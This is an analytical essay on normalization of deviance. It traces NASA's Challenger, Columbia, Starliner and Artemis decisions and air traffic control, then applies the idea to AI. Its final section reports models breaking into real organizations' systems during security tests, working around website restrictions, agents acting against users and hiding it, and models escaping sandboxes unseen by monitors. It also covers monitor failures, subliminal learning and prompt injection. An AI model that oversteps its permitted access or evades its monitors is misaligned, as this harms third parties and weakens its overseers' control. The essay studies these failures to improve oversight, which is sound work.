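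Snook's and Vaughan's accounts differ most in what an inspector would find. An inspector could detect Snook's practical drift by comparing daily practice with the manual. In the booster reviews Vaughan studied, the same inspector would have found signed waivers and completed charts for most decisions. Vaughan calls NASA's launch process "rule bound," and the paperwork fits that description, apart from failures such as the unreported launch constraint. The inspector would have had to compare one year's approvals with those of earlier years and with the original design to see that the O-ring standard had shifted. The foam losses fall somewhere between the two accounts, because NASA never met its written debris requirement but still processed each loss through official channels.

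Irving Janis's rival theory of *groupthink* holds that members of a close-knit group press each other to agree too soon. Many people have explained the Challenger teleconference this way. Roberto reports Vaughan's answer that the 34 people involved, some of whom did not know each other, were hardly a close-knit group. Even if groupthink affected the smaller group of managers in Utah, it can't explain why the same joint had been approved for years before the teleconference.

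### Drift with and without new people

A standard can drift without newcomers. The O-ring standard drifted mostly within one *cohort*, a group of people who do the same work over the same period. Mulloy recommended flying with erosion in March 1984, and he was still in charge of the boosters in October 1985, when he reported deeper erosion as normal. Boisjoly helped justify earlier flights before he argued against the last one. Both men had worked under the earlier standard and could remember it.

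People who approved last year's damage have a motive to accept today's, because rejecting it may mean admitting that they were wrong. Newcomers have approved nothing and can ask naive questions without much harm to their reputations, though they may be too junior for anyone to listen. But they cannot remember when the present level of damage would have alarmed everyone. Replacing people therefore removes one cause of drift and strengthens another, and which effect is larger probably depends on what the newcomers can check for themselves. In Jacobs and Campbell's experiment, newcomers could judge by what they saw, and the false standard faded. In Caldwell and Eve's, people kept an inherited design for longer when they thought they couldn't predict how well a new one would perform.

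The foam is a better candidate for drift between cohorts, since it came off for more than 20 years and many of the managers who judged it in 2003 had not been there in 1981. Even so, the evidence is thin, because NASA had planned for tile repairs before the first flight and several of the people involved in 2003 knew the history well. To separate the two kinds of drift, researchers would need to have veterans and newcomers independently judge the same damage, giving only half of each group the original specification. If newcomers accepted more damage than veterans, but only when they had not seen the specification, that would be good evidence that the standard had shifted as it was passed on to them.

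## 2003 to 2026: attempts to hold a standard in place

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board expected the memory of the accident to make NASA scrupulous for a time, but predicted that this effort would "inevitably dissipate." It therefore wanted changes that might still work after the fear had faded. Under these changes, managers responsible for schedules would lose control over technical standards, someone would track trends, and leaders would have to seek out disagreement.

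### The Columbia board's remedies

The Board's most ambitious proposal was an independent Technical Engineering Authority, with its own funding and no responsibility for cost or schedule. It would own the technical requirements, grant all waivers, and decide what counted as an anomaly. Previously, the managers who approved exceptions to a requirement had also been responsible for launching on time. Under the proposed arrangement, the Shuttle program manager could not have classified the foam loss on STS-112 in his own meeting as an "action" rather than an anomaly.

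The second remedy addressed the habit of judging damage one flight at a time. The Board told NASA to look "relentlessly for the next eroding O-ring, the next falling foam," collect better data, and spot trends. It also wanted NASA to recertify the whole Shuttle, from materials up to complete systems, before flying it beyond 2010. NASA had done a ten-year review after Challenger, but the Board thought it lacked rigor. A recertification compares the vehicle with its original baseline, which a readiness review normally doesn't do. The Board accepted that standards sometimes have to change, but wanted them changed only through "the most rigorous, safety-driven process."

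In Columbia's last two weeks, NASA managers took silence as agreement. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's model for handling dissent was the US Navy's nuclear reactor program, where leaders encourage minority opinions. If nobody objects to a decision there, managers have to examine it critically themselves.

NASA adopted much of this in some form. It set up the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, gave engineering and safety staff a line of authority separate from the program managers, and created a formal way to register dissent. The first test came in July 2005, when Discovery flew STS-114, the first mission after the accident. Cameras showed a large piece of foam coming off the external tank, but it missed the orbiter and the crew landed safely. NASA then grounded the shuttles for almost a year and removed the section of foam the piece had come from.

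NASA's grounding of the Shuttle fleet in 2005 is one of the clearest cases of an organization restoring a standard. It grounded the fleet over a piece of foam that had come off and hit nothing, whereas in 2002 it had not delayed the next launch after foam damaged only a booster. But the Columbia accident was still recent in 2005, and the Board had expected NASA to be careful during that period anyway. The Shuttle flew 22 times after Columbia without losing another crew, which is too few flights to show whether the reforms worked, since that record is compatible with a loss rate of up to about 13 percent per flight.

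Charles Camarda, who flew on STS-114, thinks they did not. His *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns* (2026) alleges that at several later readiness reviews, engineers defended flying with defective wing panels by citing a tool that they called conservative but that turned out not to be. Camarda is a heat-shield specialist who has been in dispute with NASA for years, so his account is informed but not neutral.

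The Board left open who would check that NASA kept the reforms going, saying only that the responsibility lay with the White House and Congress.

### Starliner and the unexplained anomaly

NASA retired the Shuttle in 2011 and in 2014 gave SpaceX and Boeing fixed-price contracts to carry its astronauts to the International Space Station. SpaceX's capsule has carried crews since 2020. Boeing's capsule, Starliner, had thruster trouble on all three of its test flights.

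The first uncrewed flight was in December 2019. An error in the mission clock made the capsule fire its thrusters far too much, and ten failed. Three more failed on the second uncrewed flight in May 2022. *We failed them*, in The Space Review, reports that tests before the first flight had shown that the thrusters could get hotter than they were qualified for. The clock error may have made this harder to see, because it could explain the 2019 failures and would not affect the next flight. In a letter quoted by NASASpaceflight (2026), NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, complained that investigators had often stopped at the immediate cause of a problem, or "accepted the issue as an unexplained anomaly."

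NASA accepted the thruster risk and launched two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, in June 2024. As Starliner approached the station, five thrusters failed and it could no longer move forward. The crew and controllers recovered four of them and docked. After a summer of tests and arguments, NASA sent the capsule home empty in September. Another thruster failed on the way down, and one more failure would have meant the loss of a crew if one had been aboard. Wilmore and Williams came back on a SpaceX capsule the following March, about nine months after launching on a trip planned to last eight to 14 days.

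Managers got the most important decision right. Much as in January 2003, they did not fully understand the damage, but this time they chose the safer option. The way they reached that decision was much less reassuring. A NASA-appointed team interviewed 66 people for a 312-page report, which NASA released on 19 February 2026. One interviewee described opposing the majority as "pushing a rock uphill." Some felt that critics had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show that it was safe. Thiokol's engineers had made the same complaint about the night before Challenger's launch.

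The investigators named three root causes, none of them a piece of hardware:

- NASA had taken a hands-off approach to the contract and knew too little about the vehicle it was accepting.
- Boeing's systems engineering had let the thrusters operate outside their qualified range.
- NASA's commercial crew program wanted two successful providers so much that it accepted more risk to get them.

They also found that the crewed flight had officially been less than six months away for 41 months of a five-year period. An eight-month test is very hard to propose under those conditions, even if, in hindsight, there would have been time for it.

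NASA took 21 months to classify the Starliner event as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, according to NASA OIG's *NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, a summary by the agency's inspector general. The category covers fatal accidents, but also any loss of control in flight or damage above $2 million, and Starliner's costs were more than a hundred times that amount. The inspector general blamed the delay on ambiguous reporting rules, while Isaacman blamed concern for the program's reputation. Both could be right, since vague rules let people do what suits them. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on NASA's safety advisory panel, said that declaring a mishap or close call soon after docking would have made it much clearer who was to decide how the crew got home.

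Starliner is only a partial example of normalization of deviance. People accepted repeated failures of the same kind of part and stopped treating a known limit as binding. But three flights are a short series of precedents, and NASA's wish for two providers was an open policy that did not develop gradually. The policy remains in place, and Isaacman defended it at the press conference where he presented the findings. He also promised that no crew would fly on Starliner until NASA and Boeing had understood and corrected the technical causes. Central Florida Public Media (2026) reported that the root cause of the thruster failures was still unknown, more than six years after the first ones.

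### The Artemis heat shield

Orion, the capsule for NASA's Artemis missions to the Moon, has a heat shield made of 186 blocks of Avcoat. During re-entry, the surface should char and wear away gradually. On Artemis I, an uncrewed flight in late 2022, pieces of char instead cracked and broke off at more than 100 places. The public first saw how bad the damage looked almost 17 months later, from photographs in NASA OIG's *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024). The inspector general warned that on a later flight, similar damage might let heat through to the capsule, or the debris might disable a parachute. He recommended that NASA understand the root cause before launching a crew on Artemis II. NASA agreed, though its leaders admitted they might never find a definitive cause.

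In December 2024, NASA announced that it had found why Orion's heat shield cracked. Orion had returned by a "skip" entry, in which it dipped into the atmosphere, rose out of it and came down again. The shield's material, Avcoat, gives off gas as it heats up, and intense heating also forms a porous char that lets the gas out. Between the dips, the heating eased and char formed more slowly, but gas kept building up inside until the pressure cracked the material. Engineers had missed this on the ground because they had tested the shield at much higher heating rates than it met in flight, reasonably assuming that a harsher test was a safer one.

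The evidence for this explanation was fairly good. Engineers examined about 200 samples from the damaged shield, ran 121 heating tests, and reproduced the cracking once they matched the flight's real conditions. The patches of the shield that had been permeable to gas from the start had not cracked. An independent team spent three months reviewing the work and agreed on the cause. It was led by Paul Hill, who had been lead flight director for the Shuttle's return to flight after Columbia.

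Replacing the Artemis II heat shield, which was already built, would have caused a long delay. NASA kept the shield and changed the re-entry so that Orion would face harsher heating for a much shorter time. It also began making more permeable blocks for the shields of later missions.

Critics objected to the decision and to the way NASA had made it. In Scientific American's *NASA's Artemis II moon mission engulfed by debate*, the heat-shield engineer Ed Pope pointed out that NASA knew how to build a better shield and was doing so for the next mission. He put the risk of a heat-shield failure on Artemis II between one in five and one in 50. He did not publish a calculation, so the range is best read as an expression of an expert's concern.

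Camarda wrote that the "Crack Indicator Tool" engineers had relied on was calibrated on samples four to six inches across and could not predict how cracks would grow in a shield 16.5 feet wide. He compared it to Crater, the equation that engineers had used beyond its limits during Columbia's last flight. He also cited a NASA chart showing that 40 to 45 percent of the medium and large pieces had come off during the first dip, before the pause blamed for the trouble. He concluded that a different trajectory "would do little to prevent spallation," the breaking off of pieces.

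Camarda had also found signs of an earlier drift in the independent team's report, where a figure showed cracking and spallation during a ground test in 2019, three years before Artemis I. When he raised it at a NASA headquarters meeting on 8 January 2026, a senior official replied that hindsight is 20/20. If Camarda describes the test correctly, it was, like the erosion on STS-2, an early departure from the design that people saw but did not pursue.

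Camarda went to that meeting hoping to argue against the launch, but by his account Isaacman opened it by saying that the decision was final. Camarda also says that Hill told the independent reviewers their report would contain no dissenting opinions, and that one reviewer at first said he would not fly on Artemis II but later changed his mind. Camarda attributes the change to a flood of one-sided information. Hill, quoted in *After critics decry Orion heat shield decision*, says that the depth of NASA's testing and the openness of its engineers persuaded the team. The full report would help decide between these accounts, but NASA released it with almost everything blacked out.

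Some people who knew the problem well disliked the shield and still supported the flight. Danny Olivas, a former astronaut who took part in the review, called it a "deviant heat shield" in a CNN report carried by KEYT, but he believed NASA had done the work needed to make the risk acceptable. Reid Wiseman, who was to command the mission, also trusted the explanation, provided NASA kept to the new re-entry path. Wiseman knew about the shield's problem before the flight, whereas Challenger's crew had not been told about the O-rings.

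Artemis II launched on 1 April 2026 and returned safely on 10 April. NASA (2026) reported soon afterward that char loss was much lower than before and consistent with the ground tests. In October, after a fuller analysis, NASA confirmed that the heat shield had performed as expected. *À 2 200 °C au retour, le bouclier d'Orion séparait les astronautes* (Lausson, 2026) reports nine damaged places, compared with 103 on Artemis I.

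The safe landing by itself proves very little, because the crew would have had a four in five chance of coming home even if Pope's most pessimistic figure had been right. The fall from 103 to nine is far better evidence, because NASA's explanation implied that the damage would shrink, while Camarda wrongly expected the new trajectory to make little difference.

His chart still raises an interesting difficulty. Suppose that the new trajectory had prevented only the losses that came after the first dip. If 40 to 45 percent of the 103 places had been damaged during that dip, then about 41 to 46 should have remained:

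0.40 × 103 ≈ 41 and 0.45 × 103 ≈ 46.

The comparison is rough because his percentages cover only larger pieces, not every damaged place. But it suggests that the new entry also reduced the damage from the early part of the descent, so the pause between dips was probably not the only cause of the damage. NASA's remedy worked better than the simplest version of its explanation would predict, which is good news for the crew and a reason to keep studying the shield.

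### Telling a revision from drift

The decision to fly Artemis II resembles the decisions about the O-rings. A part had behaved in a way its design did not allow, engineers produced an explanation and some test results, and managers under schedule pressure decided that the next flight could go ahead with the same hardware. In both cases the next flight came back safely. If the Artemis II decision was a justified revision and the March 1984 decision was the start of a drift, it should be possible to distinguish them without knowing what happened later.

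It seems useful to check whether people understand the cause, whether they set the limit before they saw the result, whether someone without a stake in the schedule can refuse, and whether everyone can still see the original requirement.

| Check | Booster O-rings, March 1984 | Starliner thrusters, before the 2024 flight | Artemis II heat shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause understood | Partly, and engineers were still disputing the measurements | No | Mostly, with the cracking reproduced in tests |
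| Limit set first | No, NASA accepted 0.090 inches after finding erosion | A limit existed, and NASA accepted operation beyond it | Engineers predicted less damage, but published no number |
| Somebody independent could refuse | No | Doubtful, since the program badly wanted a second provider | Reviewers could object, but NASA's leaders decided |
| Original requirement visible | On paper, but reviewers spoke of "allowable" erosion | Yes, but it had little effect | Yes, and NASA changed the design for later flights |

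The first check is the easiest to pass by mistake. Thiokol had an explanation in 1984 as well, and its engineers would have sincerely said they understood the erosion. An explanation deserves more trust if it makes a prediction that could turn out to be false. NASA's account of the heat shield implied that permeable patches should survive, and they had. Thiokol's account failed a test of this kind on flight 51-B, but engineers kept it anyway.

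NASA could have done better on the second check. National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test* reported before the flight that Orion's manager expected some char loss, but less than on Artemis I. That prediction could have been proved wrong, but it was loose. Sixty damaged places would also have counted as "less", and officials could easily have described that as a great improvement. NASA could have removed this ambiguity by publishing a figure in advance, along with what it would do if the damage exceeded it.

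The critics' case is strongest on the third check. An independent reviewer can be honest and still be unable to stop anything. The reviewers here depended on NASA's tests, and according to Camarda they had no money for their own. He also says that Dan Rasky, a NASA heat shield specialist, would speak publicly about his concerns only after retiring. The decision may still have been right, but a technical case that nobody is free to attack has not been tested very hard, and outsiders can't tell how much of the agreement came from persuasion.

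NASA passes the fourth check more convincingly. It never called the Artemis I damage normal, and it spent two years finding the cause, told the public that the shield needed a better material, and began making one. Later flights will test this. If NASA is right about the cause, the more permeable shields should lose hardly any char, so nine damaged places on one of them would be a bad result. If engineers instead compare that result with Artemis II and call it within experience, the revision will have turned into drift.

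Other parts of Orion drew far less debate. During Artemis I, circuit breakers in the power system opened 24 times without a command, which engineers had not expected. They traced this to radiation, changed the software and trained the crew to respond. NASA OIG noted that the risk was greater without a permanent hardware fix, and that the Orion program had accepted that risk for Artemis II. The cause was known and the program had recorded its decision, so this case does well on two of the checks. But an accepted risk is most likely to be renewed without much thought when nobody argues about it.

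### Why air traffic control held up better

Vaughan spent much of her later career studying US air traffic control, an organization that mostly works well. For her 2021 book *Dead Reckoning*, she observed and interviewed controllers at four facilities in the Boston area, beginning in 2000 and returning after the September 11 attacks and again in 2017. She wanted to know why NASA had repeated catastrophes and air traffic control did not, although both were underfunded government operations responsible for people in flight.

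Air traffic control also faced real scarcity. By the late 1970s controllers were working overtime on old and faulty equipment. They went on strike in 1981, and President Reagan fired the strikers. From the 1990s on, budget cuts and retirements caused another serious staff shortage, just as new automated systems arrived. If lack of money and schedule pressure were enough to produce normalization of deviance, it should have been widespread in air traffic control.

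Vaughan credits several features of the work. Controllers all do the same job, so none of them has to take a colleague's specialist judgment on trust. In the older control rooms, they sat close enough to hear each other's mistakes. They also argue constantly. A controller who is too busy to take another plane can answer "unable," and the controller sending it has to hold it, even though this backs up traffic elsewhere. Such refusals are routine, whereas Thiokol had never recommended against a launch before Challenger. Controllers also have a union, and in the 1990s the Clinton administration gave them a legal right to take part in designing new technology and procedures. Vaughan calls this kind of organization a *heterarchy*, where peers have authority as well as superiors, and people at different levels can openly disagree.

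Her main example is a new radar facility that opened near Boston in 2004. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control, moved controllers from Boston and from Manchester, New Hampshire, into one large, bright room. The workstations were so wide that people could no longer hear each other, and supervisors couldn't reach their controllers quickly. One controller compared it to moving "from a shoe box to an airplane hangar." Manchester's controllers received Boston salaries before they could work Boston's more difficult airspace, which caused resentment. The first two to train on that airspace failed. Controllers, managers and union representatives then formed a group that rearranged the room, divided the airspace differently and tied pay to skill. The facility became a model for others.

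At NASA, people who disliked an arrangement usually had to persuade somebody above them. Here the people doing the work could change it themselves, and they found out within minutes if a change was bad.

Vaughan admires the way controllers adapt national rules to local conditions, asking "How can we make this work here?", but Scott Snook would recognize that as the beginning of practical drift. Senior controllers also train newcomers by showing them "the way we do it here," the same way a new engineer learns what level of damage her colleagues accept. These habits can evidently repair a system or lead people away from its rules. In Vaughan's account, constant argument and quick feedback from the traffic probably make the difference.

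A more basic weakness of the comparison is that the two technologies are so different. Vaughan acknowledges that airplanes are standardized and the Shuttle was experimental. A controller sees more landings in a day than the Shuttle made in most years, so experience is a far better guide for controllers. Even with a union and a right to refuse, NASA's engineers would have had only 24 flights to learn from. Because the two organizations differ in so many ways, we can't tell from comparing them which differences kept people safe.

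On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter collided with an American Airlines regional jet that was about to land at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents in the United States, reviewed records from October 2021 to December 2024. It found that helicopters and airliners near the airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times, or about 13 times a day. In 85 of those cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

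The airport handled 944,179 airline takeoffs and landings in the same period, and none ended in a collision. This seems an overwhelming record next to the Shuttle's. But the calculation that gave a limit of about 12 percent for 24 safe launches gives, for this many operations,

1 − 0.05^(1/944,179) ≈ 0.0000032, or about 1 in 315,000.

The airport had roughly 290,000 such operations a year, so those 39 months without a collision could not rule out a rate of nearly one collision a year. As with the O-rings, the near misses provided much more information about the risk than the absence of disasters did.

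The close encounters were not necessarily violations. One helicopter route ran beneath the approach to a runway, and a helicopter flying at the route's maximum altitude could pass about 75 feet below a landing plane. Even when everyone followed the published route, avoiding a collision could depend on pilots seeing each other's aircraft in time, at night, over a lit city.

This is consistent with Vaughan's study of controllers in and around Boston. The features she credits help controllers deal with the planes they are handling, and a controller who keeps two aircraft apart has done the job, however narrow the gap. A controller can't learn from a single shift that gaps that narrow have occurred 15,000 times. The FAA had the data to find that out but did not move the helicopter route until after the collision. The Columbia board had asked NASA to assign this kind of counting to people outside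 the daily operation, who would have the time to add up the near misses and the authority to act on the total.

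## 2023 to 2026: AI developers and successive AI models

Writers on computer security have applied Vaughan's term to artificial intelligence, mostly to large language models (LLMs), which learn patterns from huge amounts of text and use them to produce more. Many LLMs now work as *agents*, running commands, opening web pages and editing files to complete a task with little supervision. They also do things their developers did not intend, and the developers have to decide which of these to accept.

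Two kinds of drift are possible. The people who build and use AI might get used to its anomalies, as NASA's managers got used to scorched O-rings. The models might also drift, if each one learns slightly looser standards of behavior from the models that helped to make it. Either could happen without the other; for example, models could get worse even if their developers' standards stay strict.

### Getting used to unreliable agents

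In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a 2025 essay on his blog Embrace The Red, the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied the term to people's "gradual and systemic over-reliance on LLM outputs," especially in agents. He argued that because LLMs are unreliable, anyone who builds a system around one should treat the model as untrusted. He worried that the industry was quietly getting used to warning signs while development went ahead.

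The programmer Simon Willison (2025) endorsed the essay because he had a similar worry about *prompt injection*, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or e-mail and a model that reads the text follows them. He wondered whether anyone would care about the danger before an attack did enough economic harm to make headlines.

A clean record is even less reassuring when there are attackers than it was for the Shuttle, because attackers, unlike the cold weather in Florida, can choose the most damaging moment. A thief can wait until thousands of companies have given agents access to their bank accounts, so several years without a serious theft would be poor evidence that the following year would be safe.

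But over-reliance on agents is drift only if the standard used to be stricter. A company that trusted agents too much from its first day has not drifted. To show normalization, someone would need records of the same people starting with a stricter standard, such as a rule that a person approves every command, and relaxing it in steps because nothing had gone wrong. Some of the most detailed public records of this kind come from an AI developer's own accounts of what went wrong in 2026.

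### Break-ins during security tests

Before releasing its Claude models, Anthropic tests how well they can attack computers. In one common exercise, a model gets a fictional scenario and has to find a hidden piece of data on another machine. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that models in three of these exercises had reached the real internet and broken into the systems of real organizations. It found the three cases by reviewing 141,006 test runs. In August it discovered a fourth case in records that its first search had missed. The models were told in all four exercises that there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake in an outside company's test environment had left the connection open.

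The fourth case dated from January 2026, so the problem had lasted for months while Anthropic tested successive models. Turner's idea of an incubation period, in which warning signs build up unnoticed, fits the open connection better than Vaughan's normalization of deviance does. NASA's engineers had seen the scorched O-rings and came to accept them, but nobody could have come to accept the break-ins because nobody had noticed them.

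The models' behavior is a better candidate for normalization, because Anthropic had seen milder versions of it. In a longer assessment that September, Anthropic identified two faults behind the break-ins. One was *biased reasoning*, in which a model explained away evidence that a system was real when that evidence interfered with its task. The other was recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish the task. The company had described both in its *system cards*, the reports it publishes with each new model. In a simulated business, for example, one model had justified fixing prices, although it had earlier called the practice unethical. Anthropic documented such behavior but still put the models into use, much as Marshall recorded erosion but continued to fly.

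Even so, this is weak evidence that Anthropic's tolerance widened. The evidence would be stronger if the company had rejected one result and later accepted a similar one. Once it knew about the break-ins, it treated them as abnormal. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic suspended outside security tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own tests and some training. It set out tighter monitoring and containment in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It also agreed to let METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI, examine its records and interview its employees.

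Anthropic's interpretation of the incidents also became stricter, whereas Marshall's interpretation of the damage on 51-B had become more lenient. In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models' written reasoning kept referring to the internet as a simulation. By September, it had concluded that this reasoning was biased and that it should not have inferred what the models believed from what they wrote.

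A similar incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, had a different cause. In nine of 43 runs of one exercise, a Claude model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organizations. AISI had deliberately given it internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), such access was standard in the institute's security tests at the time and no longer is. To tell whether this practice was a considered decision or a convenience that nobody had questioned for a while, one would need to know when AISI adopted it, why, and whether anyone reviewed those reasons as models became better at breaking into computer systems.

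### A regression within past variance

The closest parallel to the booster reviews is a choice Anthropic made while training Claude Mythos 5, the model behind the most serious of the four break-ins. Developers improve a model through *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. Anthropic had begun to build tasks with a legitimate obstacle, where a model scored well only if it accepted failure and stopped. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few of these tasks. It trained another without them and also changed that version's rewards to discourage unnecessary questions.

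Safety tests showed "a small regression" in the version trained without the new tasks. But its scores were generally comparable to those of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, and the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between training runs. Employees found this version much more usable, so the company chose it. Anthropic now regards removing the tasks as a mistake.

Mulloy used to ask whether new damage was "within our experience base," and Anthropic asked nearly the same question about a test score. The burden of proof was also similar. Anthropic had weak evidence that the new tasks made the model lazy and little evidence that they would help, so it would keep them only if there was evidence that they helped.

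Anthropic had a reasonable defense, which is that training runs really do differ by chance, and a developer who reacted to every small difference would be chasing noise. However, a check that ignores anything within the noise is a poor guard against slow change. Suppose a developer runs a test 150 times on every new model, and the rate of harmful behavior rises over four releases from 20 percent to 25, 30, 35 and finally 40. The typical size of a chance difference between the first two models, known as the standard error, is

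√(0.20 × 0.80 / 150 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 150) ≈ 0.048.

The 5-point rise is therefore about what chance alone might produce, and much the same is true of each later step. From the first model to the fifth, the rise is 20 points with a standard error of about 5.2, so it is nearly four times the size of a typical chance fluctuation. The developer would already have the data to see this, but would have to compare the newest model with the oldest.

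Anthropic later tested the effect of the missing tasks by training a new version of Mythos 5 from a point midway through the original training, with more of those tasks included. A model graded both versions for biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. The new version averaged about 2.8 and the released Mythos 5 about 4.1, compared with 5.2 at the point where they split. This is fairly good evidence that the choice mattered.

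In a related comparison, Mythos Preview averaged about 2.4 and Mythos 5 about 4. The two models were not comparable on this measure, but Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely when it chose between the versions. The O-ring limit similarly did not account for how often erosion happened.

This decision looks like an instance of the mechanism Vaughan described. A single decision does not establish drift, however, and someone did compare the two versions before choosing. Anthropic's account of Mythos 5 does not establish what the company had accepted before earlier releases, so it is unclear whether the standard had been moving. The company has promised not to accept this sort of compromise in more powerful models. After the Columbia accident, investigators expected NASA to show similar resolve, but also expected that resolve to fade.

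### Looking harder and finding more

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published on 9 October 2026, described cases in which Claude had worked around restrictions on real websites or submitted a form it should not have. The company said these cases had caused minimal harm and were "significantly less severe" than the break-ins. That is true, but almost any incident would be, just as the erosion on shuttle flight 61-A looked mild next to that on 51-B.

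Anthropic responded to these cases more strictly than that comparison might suggest. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring tools worked. According to Rijo, the company found these cases after it had searched for more incidents as serious as the break-ins, found none, and widened the search to less serious ones. At least part of the increase therefore came from looking harder, not from new problems.

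However, Anthropic did not publish the number of cases, the number of records it reviewed or the share of runs affected. Without these figures, nobody outside the company can tell whether such behavior is becoming more common.

In May, METR published a report documenting 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, sometimes hiding what they had done. The Decoder describes it as the first assessment of this kind to cover several companies, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all providing their most capable internal models. A first count can serve as a baseline but cannot show a trend. If the number is higher next year, models may have got worse, companies may be using more agents, or more people may be looking for incidents.

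### Monitors that catch less

Developers often use one AI model to monitor another. The monitor reviews an agent's actions and sometimes the reasoning the agent writes out as it works. In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues warned in *Loss of Oversight* that such methods might become less effective. They had interviewed 25 experts from companies, governments, universities and elsewhere. On 2 December their institute, AISI, followed up with test results, summarized in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated."

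According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for earlier models had been about six minutes. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning has less evidence to examine when the model can solve such problems without writing its reasoning out.

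In another experiment, AISI asked models to break out of a simulated *sandbox*, an enclosure that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without triggering an alarm in 45 percent of the attempts it made, compared with under 15 percent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 percent of its test runs. If it refused equally often in this sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about

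0.36 × 0.45 ≈ 16 percent

of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version without its usual safeguards, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

These results show what models can do when told to, so they are not evidence that developers have become more tolerant, although the reaction to them could be. The newest model tested, which AISI identifies only as DERWENT, escaped unnoticed in 32 percent of its attempts. That is lower than Mythos 5.2's rate but more than twice that of the earlier models. A developer who compared DERWENT only with Mythos 5.2 would be using the experience base as Marshall did in 1985.

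Taylor and his colleagues made a prediction in May and had measurements by December. The Columbia board found that NASA lacked this kind of trend-tracking. The researchers can publish the trend, but the developers decide whether to release a model.

### When a looser standard is a decision

Some changes in what AI developers accept are deliberate decisions rather than drift. Several companies publish safety frameworks, which set out the tests and safeguards they will apply as their models become more capable. Under Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months. When a company publishes a revised framework, anyone can compare it with the old one, and the company has to answer for the changes. Critics may be right that the new version is too weak, but they are objecting to a decision. When people inside a company slowly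 stop worrying about a test result, they leave no such text to compare.

A published framework can still drift if the company justifies each version only against the one before it. Six small reductions in its commitments, all openly announced, could add up to a policy that the company would have refused to adopt all at once. A developer could guard against this with little effort by publishing each new version next to the original and justifying the whole difference as well as the latest change.

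### How one model could shape the next

Norms can drift between AI models only if later models pick up habits from earlier ones. The most direct way is through training data. When developers train a model on another model's output, it may learn that model's faults along with its answers. Developers can filter out the faults they see, so it matters whether faults can also be passed on through data that looks harmless.

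Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that it sometimes can, an effect they called *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how they instructed a "teacher" model to display a trait, such as an obsession with cats, while it continued sequences of numbers, then trained a "student" model on those numbers. The numbers contained no reference to cats, but the student sometimes picked up the obsession and even gave answers like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in several OpenAI models and also showed it in Qwen, an open model. Another group found it in Google's Gemma.

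The title of the 2026 paper suggests that the effect may depend on how researchers train the student. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adjusts a finished model with little computation by training a small set of added numbers and leaving the rest unchanged. If subliminal learning occurs only with this method, it is much less of a concern for developers who retrain the whole model. OpenAI does not publish the details of the training service that Cloud and colleagues used, so outsiders cannot easily find out why the effect was so reliable there.

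The experiment also involved a trait that researchers had planted on purpose, and a single handover from teacher to student. Drift over many generations would require more than this. Let x be how far a model's behavior departs from the original standard. Suppose that the next model keeps a fraction f of that departure, and that its own training adds a further amount, d:

next x = f × x + d.

If each model keeps a fraction f of the previous model's departure and adds d, the total levels off at d / (1 − f) when f is less than 1. With 2 points added per generation, the total never exceeds 4 points if each model keeps half of the previous departure, and it approaches 20 if each keeps nine-tenths. It grows without limit only if nothing is lost. In Jacobs and Campbell's moving-light experiment, f was below 1 and d was zero, so the exaggeration died out. For AI models, the important unknown is how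 much of a fault survives a full round of new training, which could be very different for a love of cats and a habit of cutting corners.

Models can also influence their successors by grading them. Developers use models to score other models' work in training and in tests, and a fault the grader misses can go uncorrected or even be rewarded. Anthropic found a related weakness in one of its monitors, built on Claude Opus 4.8, when it ran the monitor over the record of the Mythos 5 break-in. Mythos 5's written reasoning kept describing its surroundings as simulated. The monitor accepted this false premise when it could read the reasoning, and flagged about 1 percent of the actions. When researchers removed the reasoning, it flagged about 50 percent.

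A grader could also distort the results on its own. To illustrate failures that developers should measure, Anthropic has used case studies of agents that altered records, hid a code change or mislabeled a transcript. A grader that consistently mislabeled transcripts in one direction could shift the next model's behavior, and people would see only the scores.

Earlier models also write code and do research for later ones, and their mistakes can become part of what everyone takes for granted. For example, Anthropic's first search for break-ins relied on AI agents and missed the records containing the fourth case, so the company's official count was three for a few weeks. People corrected it only because they reviewed the records again while preparing them for METR.

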